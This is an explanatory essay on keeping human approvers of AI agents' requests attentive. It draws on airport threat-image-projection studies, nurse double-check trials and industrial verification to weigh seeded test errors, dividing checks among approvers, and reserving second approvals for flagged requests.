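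Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this with 1% to 4% of bags, and that the software chooses the item and its position at random. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the false image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag itself. The system also tells screeners when they have missed a test.

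A screener's score is the share of false threats they catch. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low need more training, and at many airports they must pass a test before returning to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Buser and colleagues studied 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the false ones.

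One reason may be that some false threats are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. The share was 65% for images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with it in a bag. One screener's example was a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners might learn to look for signs of a fake instead of signs of a weapon. Approvers could do the same if their seeded errors were all payments with an extra zero. The tests also need renewing, because people may come to recognise them. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

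The scores are also a weak basis for rewards because they count hits and misses but not false alarms. A screener who stopped every bag would score 100%. An organisation that scored approvers this way would encourage defensive refusals, so it would also need to record how often each person refuses good requests.

It takes many tests to tell a good screener from a poor one. Buser and colleagues found that while average scores were below 90%, about 100 tests per person were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. They recommend 80% when a score has consequences for the individual, which took between 159 and 324 tests over the four years. An approver who reads 200 requests a day, 3% of them seeded as tests, would complete 100 tests in about 17 working days. At three minutes per test, that would take 18 minutes a day. An approver who reads ten requests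 a day would need more than a year. Small teams could still pool their results to estimate how much the whole group misses.

Seeded errors can also show when attention fades. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of false-threat data from checkpoints. When workload was high, the share of threats that screeners caught fell by 2% in the first ten minutes and then fell increasingly fast. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners usually changed positions after about 20 minutes. An organisation could use its own seeded errors to decide how long an approver should work without a break.

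### Whether seeding offsets the rarity of real faults

Airports also plant threats because people tend to miss what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in visual search experiments, and later found that newly trained airport screeners miss rare targets too. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the effect to people becoming more inclined to answer that nothing is there when targets are rare. An approver who has just accepted 500 good requests may similarly need stronger evidence before refusing the next one.

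Seeding should help most at the end of a sequence of approvers. In the opening example, the third approver saw a bad action about once in 8,900 requests. If 3% of requests contained seeded errors, that person would see a fault about once in 33. But the organisation would have to send each seeded error to all three approvers, even after one had refused it, and make sure the software never carried it out.

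It isn't clear that seeding errors would improve detection of real faults. Both airport studies describe better detection as a purpose of the false threats, but neither compares screeners who see them with screeners who don't. Even with seeding, only a few bags in 100 show a threat. Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who meet threats only as tests may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test. The third approver would be especially prone to this, because about 270 of every 271 faults would be seeded. At airports, frequent covert tests can counter this assumption because screeners learn of them only later. An organisation could similarly delay feedback to approvers on some seeded errors.

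The method would be simple to apply to AI agents. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command and the trials with nurses used planted errors to measure detection, but no study appears to have tested whether planting errors regularly stops several approvers from relying on one another.

### Giving each approver a different question

An organisation can divide a check among three approvers instead of asking each of them to repeat it. One might compare the payment with the invoice, another decide whether the company should be using this supplier, and a third read the agent's log to see where the request came from. This addresses lost effort, because nobody else will catch a fault that one approver misses. It can also help with shared blind spots if each approver has suitable expertise and an independent source of information.

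Dividing the work leaves each part with only one checker. In the earlier example with easier and harder faults, three similar approvers let through 17.2% of bad actions. Suppose each approver instead takes one of three questions, and each question would reveal a different third of the faults. If concentrating on one question lets each person catch 90% of the relevant faults, only 10% of bad actions get through. Dividing the work does worse than having all three check everything if each person misses more than 17.2%.

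Dividing the work is also riskier if someone stops checking. If one of the three approves everything without reading it, a third of the faults have no checker and 40% of bad actions pass. If every approver were assigned all the checks, the other two would still cover everything and let through 25% of bad actions. A fault that none of the three questions covers would pass unnoticed, so someone has to check that the list of questions is complete.

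A compromise is to have two people answer the most important question from different sources. To confirm a supplier's new bank account, one could read the signed contract while the other phones the supplier on a number the company already has. Two people still check the account, and a forged invoice is less likely to deceive both. But the phone call takes time, and some requests have no second source.

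Human Reliability describes how a chemical company redesigned its checks on materials going into a reactor. The company moved one person's check from the end of the process to the middle, so that the person was more involved in the work and knew the next person would scrutinise the check. It also gave checkers two pieces of information to compare for each product. A related technique, active linking, requires the checker to do something with each item, such as recording the unique identifier on every drum. An approval screen could require the approver to type the account number from the contract instead of clicking "approve". That would make it harder to skip the comparison, although the approver could still copy the number without considering whether the payment was due.

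The consultancy gives no error rates from before and after the redesign. Watson and Sides also found no evidence on how well the nuclear industry's standard verification methods work. These methods include separating the checker from the original action by time and distance, and having two people check at the same time and place. The best support for dividing approvals comes from the experiments on effort, in which people loafed less when their contribution didn't duplicate anyone else's. Those experiments didn't test whether divided approvals catch more faults, and no direct comparison seems to exist.

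### Reserving the second approval

A second approval takes the most staff time when it applies to every request. If an agent submits 200 requests a day and each takes three minutes to read, each required approver adds ten hours of staff time a day.

The table compares these arrangements with one that sends only 20 requests a day to a second person. It assumes that one request in 100 is bad and that the flagged 10% of requests include 60% of the bad ones. The miss rates come from the 2026 trial with nurses, in which single checks missed 34% of errors and independent double-checks missed 22%.

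| Arrangement | Staff time per day | Bad actions approved per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| One approver for every request | 10 hours | 3.4 |
| A second approver for the 20 flagged requests | 11 hours | 2.7 |
| Two approvers for every request | 20 hours | 2.2 |
| Three approvers for every request | 30 hours | No comparable trial |

Requiring two approvers for every request takes about 42 extra hours for each additional bad action stopped, compared with about seven if only flagged requests need a second approver. This saving depends entirely on the flags being better than a random choice. If they weren't, the selective rule would also take about 42 hours.

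Selecting which requests get a second review looks even better if the flagged actions are more dangerous. If a bad action among them does ten times the damage of any other bad action, the flagged actions account for 94% of the potential damage. Giving only that tenth of the requests a second review would then provide 94% of the protection of giving one to every request.

These figures assume that the organisation hires enough people. If it has only two approvers and each request needs one approval, each person can read half of the 200 requests in five hours, at three minutes per request. If both must approve every request in the same five hours, the second signature adds no working hours, but each person has only 90 seconds per request to find a fault.

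The Swedish MASAI trial is the closest thing to a real test with several checkers. It reserved the second radiologist for women with the highest AI risk scores, but the AI also helped the radiologists, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reserving the second check. Nurses' optional double-checks were associated with fewer errors, but the checks weren't randomly assigned. For AI agents, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports a simulation in which a higher threshold for human approval cut reviewers' workload by a third with little change in harm, but the simulation assumed how reviewers behave instead of measuring it.

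Selection saves time, but Yan's experiment gave no evidence that it improves attention. Flags based on risk can also miss requests that look harmless, such as the one to send the auditor a file, and a first approver who is confidently wrong won't ask for a second opinion. A random sample would cover some of these requests. Sending 5% of the 180 unflagged requests to a second person would add nine reviews, or 27 minutes, a day. It would also show how often the second person objects to a request the first has approved.

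Preferably, the first approver should not know which requests will also go to a second approver. If deleting a database always requires a second signature, the first approver may check those requests less carefully, even though a missed error there would do the most damage. The early-career nurses in the 2026 trial caught fewer errors as first checkers than when they checked alone. Approval software could hide the second-signature requirement until the first approver has answered, although experienced users would probably guess which actions have it.
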